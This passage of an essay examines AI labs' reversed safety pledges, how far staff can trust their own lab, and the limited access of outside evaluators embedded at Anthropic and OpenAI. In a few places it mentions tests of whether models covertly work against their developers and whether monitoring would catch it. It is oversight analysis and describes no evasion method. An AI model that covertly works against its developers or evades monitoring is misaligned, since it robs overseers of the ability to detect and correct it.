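|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To pause if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability | It replaced the promise in February 2026 | Some promises make sense only if other developers make them too |
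| OpenAI | To release only models it rated as medium risk or lower once safeguards were in place (2023) | In April 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its requirements | Another developer might release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| OpenAI | To give outside evaluators "employee-like access" (September 2026) | It began with narrower pilots in November | There are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, and access should deepen over time |
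| Google | Not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms (2018) | It dropped the pledge in February 2025 | There is global competition over AI, and democracies should lead |

The rows in the table are not equally serious, and some of the reasons are good. OpenAI attached conditions to its change. It said it would first confirm that the risks really had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Its evaluators may still get the access Sam Altman promised.

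Still, three of the four reasons are about competitors. If every lab relaxes its rules when a less careful rival gets close, each lab's safety depends partly on the others'. The two risks in the trust gap will tend to converge when the race is tightest. An employee who estimates the gap from how their lab behaves today is probably seeing it at its widest.

### Does any lab's record justify a trust gap?

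Anthropic has the best claim to its staff's trust. It topped the safety index, and Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, thought Anthropic far more responsible even as he resigned. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical about the company's risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it had no obligation to reveal. The August report moderately improved his opinion of the company, assuming it hadn't silently left out the worst, which outsiders can't check.

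Some evidence also supports the "race to the top" that Dario Amodei describes. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that both Altman and Musk backed his September 2026 proposal that leading labs host outside evaluators. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it also narrows the gap between the labs.

Adler's judgement is much less favourable. He told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. Those researchers could be right even if Anthropic's staff are also right that their lab is the safest, because Anthropic may be the most likely to build superintelligence first. Suppose Anthropic has a 60% chance of building it first and would then have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a reckless rival has a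 20% chance of building it first and would then have a 35% chance of causing one. Anthropic's risk would be 20 percentage points lower than the rival's if it came first, but its overall chance of causing a catastrophe would be 9%, compared with the rival's 7%.

Mikhail Samin, who thinks Anthropic's capabilities researchers are making a mistake, attacks the company's integrity. He reports that early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model did push the frontier. Some employees have replied that the company never explicitly committed to not doing so. Samin also points out that in 2023 Anthropic said it should act as though alignment might prove extremely hard until it had enough evidence otherwise. In July 2025, Amodei said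 he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the view that people would be unable to control the technology.

Samin asks staff how likely this record would be if their leaders cared more about winning than about safety, and how likely it would be if their leaders were trustworthy. This is the right comparison, because the record is evidence only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. He also suggests that staff write down in advance what would make them leave, which would make it harder to explain away each disappointment.

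Samin gives better reasons to avoid complacency about Anthropic than to rank it lower among AI labs. Informal conversations from 2022 are hard to reconstruct, and a company can change its strategy honestly, though it ought to say so. More importantly, he lists only one company's faults. A similar list for OpenAI would start with exit agreements that threatened equity people had already earned. Some of his complaints also reflect the high standard Anthropic set for itself. He accuses it of betraying a promise to stay behind the frontier, an accusation nobody makes against Meta.

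The evidence supports a modest preference for Anthropic over OpenAI and a firmer one for either over Meta or xAI. It doesn't measure how large the differences are. But in the two-lab example, hurrying was justified only if the gap exceeded 10 points, and Anthropic and OpenAI, with the same grade, similar incidents and similar excuses, don't look that far apart. An employee who believes they are would need evidence that the evaluators haven't seen.

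### What outside evaluators can now see

Until recently, evaluators saw far less than staff did. That began to change in autumn 2026, after several labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, and that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially.

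Six METR staff now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk team. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. According to IT之家, Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their staff.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, on narrower terms. The table describes each arrangement, including METR's at Anthropic.

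| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can redact certain kinds of information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Only one training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with restricted conversations with staff |
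| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained of limited access across the whole programme. Only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. She thought conversations with staff were important because "they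 help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on its approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. He said Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. Doubts about the programme had grown by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to Apollo, this might leave it unable to say whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour.

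### What the labs may still hide

Anthropic cannot veto what the embedded METR team publishes, but it can remove information in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than the earlier ones, under which Anthropic had the right to block a whole review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which gave METR's verdict on another part of the August report, was published under those earlier terms, though Anthropic removed nothing from it.

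Redactions can still remove most of the key evidence from an outside assessment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could speed up other developers. Someone who fears a race could reasonably withhold it for that reason, but a company would also want to withhold it for commercial reasons, and readers can't separate the two motives. They have to take METR's word for its conclusions instead of Anthropic's.

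OpenAI's assessors face similar rules. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is normal practice for security holes, but delaying a finding about whether the company can be trusted mostly helps the company.

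Both groups have kept the useful right to explain how their work was limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this freedom as essential, and Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company should see a damaging result even if the public never does.

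### Can evaluators replace self-assessment?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have to step aside.

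Friendship deserves more attention than payment, which is the usual worry. In the experiments on advisers, having a side biased people's private judgements whatever they earned. METR's evaluators don't take Anthropic's money, but they may share some of its staff's blind spots if they have the same friends, offices and general outlook.

However, METR published conclusions that Anthropic can't have liked in November, two weeks before the company's stock market listing, when bad news was especially damaging. That doesn't prove METR would be equally firm about something that threatened the company's survival. Anthropic prefers the comparison to a bank examiner, but METR, unlike an examiner, has no legal right to be inside the company and no regulator behind it that can act on what it finds.

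Embedded evaluators could still compare labs directly, which staff can't. METR already works inside Anthropic and has agreed to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If both labs gave METR the same access and let it publish answers to the same questions, staff could check their own ranking of the labs against its findings. For now, the terms differ so much that a worse report on one lab might only mean that its evaluators had seen more.

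The most important question for the race is whether a lab's leaders would give up a lead when the time came. Evaluators can examine models, logs and safeguards, but even equal access would not let them examine a decision the leaders have not yet made.
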